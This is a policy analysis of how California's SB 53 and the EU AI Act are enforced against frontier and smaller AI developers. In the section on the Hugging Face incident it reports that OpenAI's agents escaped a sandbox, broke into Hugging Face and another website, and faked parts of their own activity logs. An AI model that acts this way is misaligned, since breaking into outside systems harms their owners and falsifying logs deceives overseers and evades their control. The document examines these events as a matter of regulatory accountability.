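Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests and that its internal experts agreed.

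OpenAI also said that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxies. It accepted those proxies and assumed that the model fell short on autonomy, even though it assumed that the model was High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous work.

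Several outside readers thought that the framework was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it. They included Mowshowitz, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, the advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53. All three are frequent critics of the industry. No court has considered the framework's wording.

The timing of OpenAI's clarification is a problem whichever reading is right, because OpenAI published it in the document that accompanied the release and nobody could challenge it beforehand. Under SB 53, OpenAI could have rewritten the passage openly and justified the change within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law only requires a company to pick its own plan, change it when necessary, and be honest about it.

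The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing California's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public case over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed by December 2026.

The same complaint would be weaker today because OpenAI has since named the less specific Frontier Governance Framework as its SB 53 framework. In February, Nolan described the commitments at issue as legally binding in California, but by July she was describing the Preparedness Framework as voluntary.

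### The Hugging Face incident and the duty to report

Governments should learn from incident reports when something has gone wrong, whatever a developer has promised in its documents. The first prominent test of this reporting came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part on 21 July.

California did not require OpenAI to report the incident. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Most of SB 53's categories of reportable incident depend on death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody had reported any. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a second reason, that the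 law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

The second reason is weaker than the first. The exclusion applies to SB 53's category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive their developer. METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. One could therefore argue that OpenAI had to report the incident even though nobody was hurt, if it also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgment first, and it has little reason to report an incident when the case is unclear.

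A report might not have told the public much anyway, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The details came out because OpenAI published them and let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigate. OpenAI limited what they could look at. The investigators covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

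Other incidents became public with less help from the company. Reuters linked OpenAI to a case in May in which agents had hijacked a German website, and Mission Local notes that SB 53 did not cover that case either. The Office of Emergency Services replied that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Excluding a criminal break-in to a company's payroll system is reasonable, but here the company's own models carried out the attacks.

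The Code fits the incident better because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if no one was injured, and because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market. If the five days began by 21 July, OpenAI's first report was due by 26 July, a week before the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. It does not seem to be public whether the AI Office was one of them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the European reporting duty worked.

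The incident also revived the dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires the company to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified suitable safeguards. Some experts thought the models had reached that level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*). Johnston leaned the same way but saw room for argument, because the threshold refers to software flaws "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the flaws in this case qualified. OpenAI did not directly answer whether the models had reached the Critical level and said it was conducting a review. The agents had reportedly worked by themselves for days, which would make it hard for OpenAI to repeat its February argument about autonomy.

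### Prosecutors turn to older laws

On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in 14 other states told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They demanded that it preserve documents and protect whistleblowers from retaliation. They also asked it to stop its internal tests of advanced hacking until it could show it was able to run them safely.

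California opened a formal investigation of OpenAI and served it with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November, alleging in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

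This is in effect an accusation of decoupling, but the state's two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, and neither is brought directly under SB 53. California's unfair competition law covers "unlawful" business practices, so a breach of another statute could support the unfair competition claim.

The older law has some advantages for a prosecutor. The state is seeking court orders and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, though the penalty it requests, $2,500 per violation from each defendant, is far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. A claim about misleading statements can also use anything OpenAI told the public, not only its SB 53 framework.

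OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. It also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, as quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

### The EU's first requests for information

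The EU's AI Office began using its enforcement powers within weeks of receiving them. It most likely sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received requests, so the date of 29 August in an article on the legal site Mondaq cannot be right for the first ones.

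The companies very probably had to answer the requests, though this is less obvious. Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", and in EU competition cases a company may decline a simple request. Mondaq describes a similar rule for some AI systems, meaning products built on models. For the models themselves, however, it cites Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission require information, and Article 101, which lets it fine a developer that ignores a request. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, had also said that such requests would become mandatory in August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

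One set of requests went to developers of advanced models and concerned safety and security. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the Commission asked how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, what they do about the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The question about recommendations is a good test for decoupling, because a developer can describe outside testing at length in its Model Report and still ignore the testers' advice.

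The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Failing to write a required summary is ordinary non-compliance, but some of these companies may not have been late, since the deadline for models that predate the rules is August 2027.

Developers are also reporting on themselves when they answer these requests. The Commission can go further and evaluate a model itself under Article 92, and it can then require corrections or restrict the model's sale. These evaluations need staff, and only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff were working on AI safety when Virkkunen gave the figures, before the enforcement powers began. The Commission appears to have issued no fine or formal finding against a model developer by early December.

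### Audits

An auditor with access to a company's records could settle facts that the Midas Project had to infer from a system card. In 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits by outside firms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, then wrote SB 53 without the audits. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

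Annual audits begin in Illinois in 2028, but an audit could come months after a disputed release. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a model ships, and the Illinois audits may not fill that gap.

Two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern who checks AI developers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. An auditor's independence matters a great deal when the company chooses and pays the auditor, and even more when certification limits the company's liability.

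The result of a compliance audit also depends on which document the auditor checks the developer against. Gallagher expects an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its Frontier Compliance Framework, because she thinks Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to satisfy.

### Do fines for broken promises reward vague ones?

SB 53 penalises a company for violating its own framework, so a lawyer reviewing the draft has a reason to replace numbers with vaguer wording. If every company follows its lawyer's advice, their frameworks will become more alike because they will all be vaguer and harder to check.

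Three cases that Gallagher describes show how much precision matters. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it could not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model, but anyone could compare the two numbers. (A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49%. Either the limit was working or xAI had trained the model to the test.)

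Google made a looser promise in its framework, which calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model applied, then added that it had done further ones. Vaguer promises made it harder for the Midas Project to show a breach, and OpenAI could dispute even what its own framework meant.

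These cases show that vague text is easier to defend, but they don't show that the law led anyone to write it, since xAI's framework and the disputed wording in OpenAI's both predate SB 53. A better test is to look at a company that changed its text once a breach could cost it money.

Anthropic seems to be one such developer. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, it issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its central pledge to pause development if it could not meet its own safety standards. Anthropic had already named a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, as the one for complying with California's law. The attorney general could not have fined the company under SB 53's framework clause for breaking the pledge, so fear of that fine is unlikely to be why Anthropic dropped it.

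Anthropic's staff gave other reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. Still, his account suggests that strict promises, apart from any legal risk, can distort the test results that trigger them.

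Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that investors and competition would lead companies to discard such policies once they became inconvenient. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute has also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Commercial pressure explains this pattern better than SB 53 does.

The split between Anthropic's two documents is stronger evidence for the argument. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers that carry no binding safeguards. One would expect this from a company limiting its legal exposure. That motive doesn't fully explain the split, however, because the compliance framework also has cyber tiers that the voluntary policy lacks.

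The size of the penalty also complicates the argument that enforceability leads to vague text. Gallagher objects that a maximum of $1 million per violation does little to deter companies this large. When she wrote, Anthropic was reportedly approaching $20 billion in annualised revenue, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. A fine too small to deter a breach should also be too small to make a company rewrite its promises. If enforceability does lead to vague text, the likelier causes are the publicity of a lawsuit and the internal documents that a company would have to hand over.

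SB 53 requires companies to address a list of topics, but they can still do so in general terms. The Code limits vagueness more by requiring measurable tiers, because the AI Office can object to vague ones. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, considers SB 53's flexibility a possible strength because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to set good standards.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements, so a company that publishes a reassuring framework and ignores it risks a penalty. Legislators weakened this part before passing the bill by exempting good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company in OpenAI's position in February could argue that it had honestly misjudged its own ambiguous wording.

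Whistleblowers may be the best remedy when a developer departs from its own documents, because employees can see both the documents and the practice. But legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protection. The EU's whistleblower channel seems wider. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, it is open to people "working with" developers of AI models.

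California's lawsuit against OpenAI may matter more than any of these. If a court accepts that a company's public assurances about safety can be misleading under consumer law, companies will no longer be able to shield a promise from prosecutors by moving it into a voluntary policy. They might then keep their promises more carefully, or they might make all their public statements vaguer, including the voluntary policies, which are now the more informative documents.

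A developer that warns openly about danger takes a similar risk. Four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November. Their filing, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. In one of these, from its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

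## Do smaller developers have to adapt?

The disputes in Sacramento and Brussels have mostly involved some of the world's richest companies. Most AI developers are far smaller, and very few of them have to write a safety framework or test for dangerous capabilities. Europe's rules cover many more small companies than America's do, but mainly require them to describe their models and training data.

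### Four groups of small developers

The compute thresholds are easier to picture as money. Suppose that a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs €2 an hour. (Both figures are rough assumptions, and real prices vary a great deal.) One training run at each threshold would then cost:

| Threshold | Operations | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model (EU) | 10^23 | €140,000 |
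| Systemic risk presumed (EU) | 10^25 | €14 million |
| Frontier model (SB 53) | 10^26 | €140 million |

A company below all three thresholds normally has no obligations under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lowest threshold. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 because training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that many operations.

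Some companies above the threshold are also exempt because their models do only one kind of task. The Commission's examples include models that used 10^24 operations to learn to transcribe speech, play chess or predict the weather. But an unusually versatile model can count as general-purpose even if it falls below the threshold. Other parts of the AI Act apply regardless of size. For instance, the Act bans "nudifier" apps from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

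A company above SB 53's compute threshold but below its revenue threshold is small only in revenue. At the assumed prices, it has spent around €140 million on one training run, so it probably has wealthy investors. It does not have to publish a safety framework, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists as a duty of large frontier developers only. It still has to publish a short transparency report and report critical safety incidents, and it may not punish whistleblowers. But SB 53's civil penalties are aimed at large frontier developers, so it is less clear what California could do if a smaller one ignored these duties.

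Before its amendment, New York's RAISE Act covered companies that had spent at least $100 million on compute, which could have included a well-funded start-up with no sales.

The EU has no revenue threshold. The same start-up's model is at least ten times over the EU threshold for systemic risk, so if the start-up sells it there, it has the same safety duties as OpenAI. A company can therefore get the lightest treatment in California and the heaviest in the EU for the same model.

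The third group consists of companies that put an ordinary general-purpose model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines lists what they must do:

- keep technical documentation of the model and give it to the AI Office on request
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training
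- appoint a representative in the EU, if the company is based elsewhere.

The technical documentation has to describe how the developer tested the model and what it found. But these duties do not require the developer to test whether the model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, so a developer that tested only translation quality would report only those tests.

Entering this group takes a training run costing about €140,000, which even a very small company can afford. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, had identified at least 201 models above the line and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The count is old and includes several models from the same large companies, so it is a poor guide to how many small companies the rules cover today. However, the AI Office does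 pursue companies other than the few frontier developers, as it did in August 2026 with requests about missing training summaries.

### When fine-tuning makes a company responsible for a model

The last group fine-tunes models that other companies trained. In the AI Act, a model's "provider" is the company legally responsible for it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

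Take Birch, an invented company with 40 employees and revenue of €5 million a year. It wants a model for legal work, so it takes one with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and trains it further on 2 billion tokens of contracts and court judgments. The usual rule of thumb for training compute gives:

- **Original training:** 3.6 × 10^25 operations
- **One-third line:** 1.2 × 10^25 operations
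- **Birch's fine-tuning:** 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^9) = 4.8 × 10^21 operations

Birch used 1/2,500 of the compute that would have made it a provider. At the prices assumed above, it spent about €6,700, and reaching the threshold would have cost nearly €17 million. Because Birch trained the whole of the same model, the compute threshold is in effect a limit on data. Birch would have reached it by training on 5 trillion tokens, a third of what the original developer used.

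The threshold is lower for a company that does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. For other models, it becomes a third of 10^23. Suppose another company trained the same 400-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion new tokens, using 4.8 × 10^24 operations. That is well below the actual threshold but above the substitute, so the company would become a provider only if it could not determine or estimate the original compute.

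A company that builds on another developer's model could easily not know how much computing power was used to train it. The Commission's FAQ includes computing resources in the documentation for authorities but not in its list of what developers must tell the companies that build on their models. Without that figure, a company would need to know the number of parameters and training tokens to make its own estimate.

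A company that crosses the threshold by modifying an ordinary general-purpose model becomes a provider, but it has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission treats the modified version as having systemic risk too. The company must then notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties, even if its changes made the model no more dangerous.

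The Commission says a relative threshold is fairer than a fixed one. Training on the same amount of data takes more compute when the model is bigger, so a fixed threshold would penalise companies that modify large models. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the relative threshold, and describes it as mainly "forward-looking".

The rule's weakness is that compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes the risk. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take little compute, yet it could change the risk far more than training it on trillions of tokens of medieval history. The test is only indicative, and the Commission says it will judge each case individually, but a company that has used one 2,500th of the compute is unlikely to ask whether it has become a provider.

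If Birch fine-tuned the model through an online service and the original developer kept control of the weights, the Commission could regard the original developer, rather than Birch, as the company that modified it.

Under a different rule, Birch could become a provider without training a model. Some developers may clearly bar others from distributing or using their model in the EU. If Birch obtained such a model outside the EU, built it into a product and sold that product in the EU, the Commission would treat Birch as the model's provider. Birch would then have to document a model made by another company, possibly without that company's help.

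SB 53 has no one-third rule, and it seems to leave open whether a company that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model counts as having trained a frontier model itself. Birch's low revenue would exempt it from most of the law's duties either way.

### Relief for small companies

The AI Act makes allowances for smaller companies, but mostly for those that sell high-risk AI systems. These are products for sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and they have their own set of rules.

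In July 2026 the EU extended several of these allowances to "small mid-caps", companies too large to count as small or medium-sized enterprises. Orrick gives the limits as fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The amendments, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), let these companies and smaller ones use a simplified form for technical documentation. They also get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can develop and test products under an authority's supervision. They can simplify their quality management too, as long as it still gives the required level of protection.

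None of this changes Articles 53 and 55, which set out the main duties for model developers. Birch would get a shorter form if it sold software for choosing employees, but not if it released its own general-purpose model.

The difference is largest for fines. For high-risk systems, the Act usually caps fines at a percentage of turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is higher. For small companies, the cap is whichever is lower, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. If Birch answered a national authority's request with misleading information, its fine would be capped at 1% of its turnover (€50,000), because that is less than the fixed sum of €7.5 million.

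Fines for model developers come under Article 101, where the higher figure applies to everyone. The European Commission's *Article 101* page, which includes the July amendments, shows no lower maximum for small companies. If Birch were a model provider and misled the Commission, the maximum would be €15 million, or 300 times as much. The Commission must consider proportionality, so it would be very unlikely to demand three years' revenue from a company with 40 employees. But Birch's lawyers would have to tell it that the law allows such a fine.

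The Code's allowances depend more on risk than on size. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says effort should be proportionate to the risks, so a small company with a very capable model should still expect to do substantial work. This makes sense as safety policy, because a stolen model is equally dangerous whatever the size of the company it was stolen from.

Small companies had complained during the drafting. ACT | The App Association, a trade group for app developers, welcomed some progress in the third draft but said that small and medium-sized companies were "still being sidelined in practice". Its members would benefit from lighter rules, and the drafters later revised that text.

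### The small companies that signed the Code

Some small companies have signed anyway. The latest available version of the European Commission's list has 21 names, plus xAI. The Commission does not give their sizes, but eight are plainly large: Amazon, Anthropic, Fastweb, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and ServiceNow. Most of the other 13, such as the French start-up Pleias, appear to be small or medium-sized, although Mistral and Cohere probably no longer are.

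The list also does not show which chapters each company signed, except that xAI signed only the safety chapter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the Code, companies that neither have nor plan to build a model with systemic risk need not sign that chapter. Those that do sign it are expected to specify which of their models it will cover. A small company's name on the list is therefore weak evidence that it tests for dangerous capabilities. It may have accepted only the duties on transparency and copyright, which the AI Act imposes on it anyway.

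An earlier version of the European Commission's list had 28 names besides xAI. Eight of those, including Lawise, Cyber Institute and re-inventa, are no longer on it, but none of the eight is a well-known developer. The only new name is AI Studio Delta.

The Commission gives no reason for the departures. Some of the eight companies may have withdrawn as enforcement approached. Others may never have had a general-purpose model, since the Code is also open to companies that might develop one in future. Signing would have required almost nothing of them and let them tell customers that they took regulation seriously. The Commission encourages this by promising signatories "increased trust" from itself and others.

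### Pressure from customers and suppliers

A company that the model rules exempt can still need documents because its customers need them. The clearest example is in the AI Act itself. Under the new wording of Article 25 in the Official Journal of the European Union, anyone who supplies a model for use in a high-risk system must make a written agreement with the company that sells the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the seller needs to comply with the Act. An exception for some free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models.

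This duty has no compute threshold. Suppose Birch trains its own tiny model with far fewer than 10^23 operations, and a software company uses it to rank job applicants. Birch would have to agree in writing to explain the model, and the July amendments allow fines if it doesn't. The duty applies from December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2028 for systems in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

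Small companies can easily avoid a related duty. If a customer turns a company's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original company normally has to hand over documentation and help with testing, but not if it has clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. Many companies will probably add such a statement to their terms of sale, which would change only their paperwork.

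Birch can also pass on to its customers much of what the model's original developer is required to tell it about the model. Birch's documents may then look like that large developer's, because parts of them will be copies.

Public authorities are likely to be more demanding customers than private ones. A high-risk system on the market before the new rules start can usually stay there without complying unless its design changes significantly. But if public authorities are meant to use it, the supplier must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A small company that sells to both a city council and a private employer therefore has a reason to prepare the documents for both.

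Private customers, such as banks or hospitals, may also send suppliers a standard questionnaire about AI, and their lawyers may not bother to write a shorter version for small suppliers. Birch could answer some of the questions by pointing to its signature on the Code, or could fill in METR's free template if a customer wanted a full safety framework. Whether small developers have to adapt depends heavily on how often customers ask for such a framework, which can't be determined from the legal texts.

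The argument that insurers and investors will put pressure on smaller developers rests more on incentives than on law. The AI Act does not require model developers to buy insurance, but an insurer could still ask for test results before covering a small company against claims. Anthropic has warned that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, but a legal assistant from Birch is likely to pose a far smaller risk, so the warning is little help in predicting what Birch's insurer would want.

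A start-up that hopes to grow past a regulatory threshold, or to sell itself to a larger company, will find it much easier to record its training data as it goes than to reconstruct the list years later. An investor who expects either outcome could sensibly insist on such records from the start, but has less reason to pay for a biological-weapons test of a model with no capabilities in biology.

Most of these routes spread documentation rather than safety testing. A customer that uses a model to rank job applicants wants to know whether the model is accurate and fair, but has no particular use for an estimate of whether it could escape human control.

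### What compliance costs

The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act acknowledge that the compliance burden has been "heavier than expected" and attribute this to late standards and slow national preparations. The Council of the European Union repeats a similar argument from the Commission's original proposal to simplify the law, that delays could significantly raise costs for businesses. Both statements concern high-risk systems more than models, and neither estimates the size of the burden. The Commission also had a reason to emphasise the cost, since it was arguing for its own plan.

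The main difficulty for small companies is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Writing a copyright policy takes a lawyer about as long for a company with 40 employees as for one with 40,000. Outside evaluators also need about the same time to test a model, whatever the size of the company that owns it.

Suppose the documents for an ordinary general-purpose model cost €100,000 a year, enough for one part-time specialist and some legal advice. Suppose the full European safety duties cost €2 million a year, enough for a small team, outside evaluators and better security. Both amounts are invented for illustration. The last column gives the maximum fine under Article 101.

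| Annual revenue | Ordinary duties (€100,000) | Full safety duties (€2 million) | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5 million | 2% of revenue | 40% | €15 million (300%) |
| €50 million | 0.2% | 4% | €15 million (30%) |
| €5 billion | 0.002% | 0.04% | €150 million (3%) |

As a share of revenue, the smallest company pays 1,000 times as much as the largest. If its profit before these costs is 10% of revenue, the ordinary duties take a fifth of that profit, and the full safety duties would cost four times that profit.

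The table exaggerates the difference in one respect, because large developers release more models and get more questions from regulators. If the company with revenue of €5 billion spent 50 times as much on the ordinary duties, or €5 million, that would be 0.1% of its revenue. The smallest company would still spend 20 times as large a share of its revenue.

Costs as high as 40% of revenue should also be rare. The full safety duties apply only to companies that have a model with systemic risk, and training one from scratch would cost about €14 million at the prices assumed earlier. Few companies with revenue of €5 million can afford that, and those that can rely on investors' money. For a start-up that has raised €200 million, €2 million a year is 1% of its funds, so comparing the cost with revenue alone overstates the burden.

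Cheaper computing could make such cases more common. If the price of computation halved every two years, a training run of 10^25 operations that cost €14 million in 2026 would cost €3.5 million in 2030. Many more small companies could then exceed the threshold, which legislators meant for the most advanced models. The Commission's FAQ says it must adjust the threshold when technological developments make this necessary. If the Commission raises it too slowly, small companies will take on duties meant for the largest laboratories, but raising it too quickly will exempt some dangerous models.

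## Do developers of open-weight models have to adapt?

In the EU, a developer that publishes its model's weights can have fewer duties if the model is below the systemic-risk threshold. Above the threshold, it has the same duties as other developers, and several are hard to carry out once anyone can download the model. Developers' responses have varied widely. Meta refused to sign the Code but wrote a fuller safety framework. Mistral signed it but had published no framework by June 2026, and neither had DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai.

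### What the EU exempts

The AI Act exempts developers who release general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence from three of its five ordinary duties. They do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities, prepare documentation for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU if they are based outside it. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Models developed for research may also be wholly or partly exempt, according to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a community guide.

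The European Commission's guidelines (2025) give two reasons for the exemption. Open models help research and the European economy, and a developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model is already fairly transparent. But the weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the duties on training data and copyright remain.

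An open-weight model does not automatically qualify. Its licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it for free, and the Commission gives examples of terms that are and are not acceptable:

| Term in the licence | Can the model qualify? |
|---|---|
| Users must credit the developer | Yes |
| Anyone who redistributes the model must keep similar terms | Yes |
| No use in applications that pose a significant risk to public safety | Yes, if the restriction is proportionate and non-discriminatory |
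| Research or non-commercial use only | No |
| Extra licence needed above a certain number of users | No |
| Separate licence needed for certain commercial uses | No |

Meta's Llama models, probably the best-known American open-weight family, appear to fail this test. Their licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. Very few companies are that large, but the Commission makes no exception for high user thresholds.

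The Commission also defines charging for a model broadly. A developer loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own website and shows users adverts there, or if it collects their personal data for anything other than security. It may still sell optional support or a premium version if the basic model stays free.

### Where the exemption ends

The developer of a model with systemic risk gets no exemption, whatever the model's licence, and has all five ordinary duties plus the safety duties. The exemption exists because publishing the weights makes a model easier to inspect, but publishing them does not show that anyone has tested whether the model could help make a weapon.

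A developer cannot escape the systemic-risk class by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk. Many open-weight developers could argue more convincingly that their models are behind the leaders. The class is meant for models that match the most advanced ones, and the Commission expects that standard to rise. A company that used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model could submit benchmark results showing that the model is well behind, but the company would bear the burden of proof.

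The threshold depends on compute, which people can easily confuse with the size of a model. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Europe's "conditional need" for Chinese models, states that frontier models with at least 70 billion parameters have the full systemic-risk duties. The Act contains no such rule. By the usual rule of thumb, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes

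6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations,

which is below the threshold of 10^25. The developer would need about 24 trillion tokens to reach it.

Much larger models can also fall below the threshold. Many open-weight developers use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters are used for each token, and only those count in the rule of thumb. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.9 × 10^24 operations.

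Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, makes compute an even less reliable measure because the Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model. It does count the compute used to generate the training text, unless that text is publicly accessible.

Suppose a company has a model with 400 billion parameters that took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. It uses this model to write a trillion tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token:

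2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 operations.

The developer then trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, including the new text, which takes another 4.2 × 10^24 operations. The total for the smaller model is 5 × 10^24, half the threshold, even though it may have acquired much of the larger model's knowledge. The Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk, but it would first have to notice that the model was unusually capable.

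### California has no exemption

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes no exception for open models. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which covers publishing the weights. An open-weight developer above the law's thresholds therefore has the same duties as a closed one. Alibaba's model developers, for example, could not avoid these duties by claiming to be a small company, because the whole group's revenue would count.

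The law mentions the open-source community only once, where it requires California's Department of Technology to consider that community's views when recommending whether to update the law's main definitions. The department must make these recommendations by January 2027 and every year after that.

### Duties that assume control of the model

Suppose that Alder, the invented developer with a model above both thresholds, publishes the model's weights. It can still write a framework, test the model and describe the results much as a closed developer would, but it will have difficulty with duties that continue after release.

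Alder can monitor use of the model on its own servers and block customers who abuse it, but it can't see what people do with downloaded copies. The Code suggests alternatives, such as searching software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people are using a model. Before release, Alder could also set up a public channel for reporting misuse and ask the cloud companies that will host the model to share what they learn. These measures would catch some careless users, but probably not someone who runs a private copy and tells nobody about it.

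This also makes incidents harder to report. The deadlines start when Alder learns that its model was involved. A closed developer may discover this from its own logs, but if criminals fine-tune a downloaded copy of Alder's model and rename it, Alder may find out months later from a news story, or never. California partly makes up for this by letting the public report incidents too, so a victim or researcher could tell the Office of Emergency Services about a case that Alder had missed.

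Safeguards are the hardest problem, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filters and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The Code calls for safeguards that can withstand such fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer releases the model.

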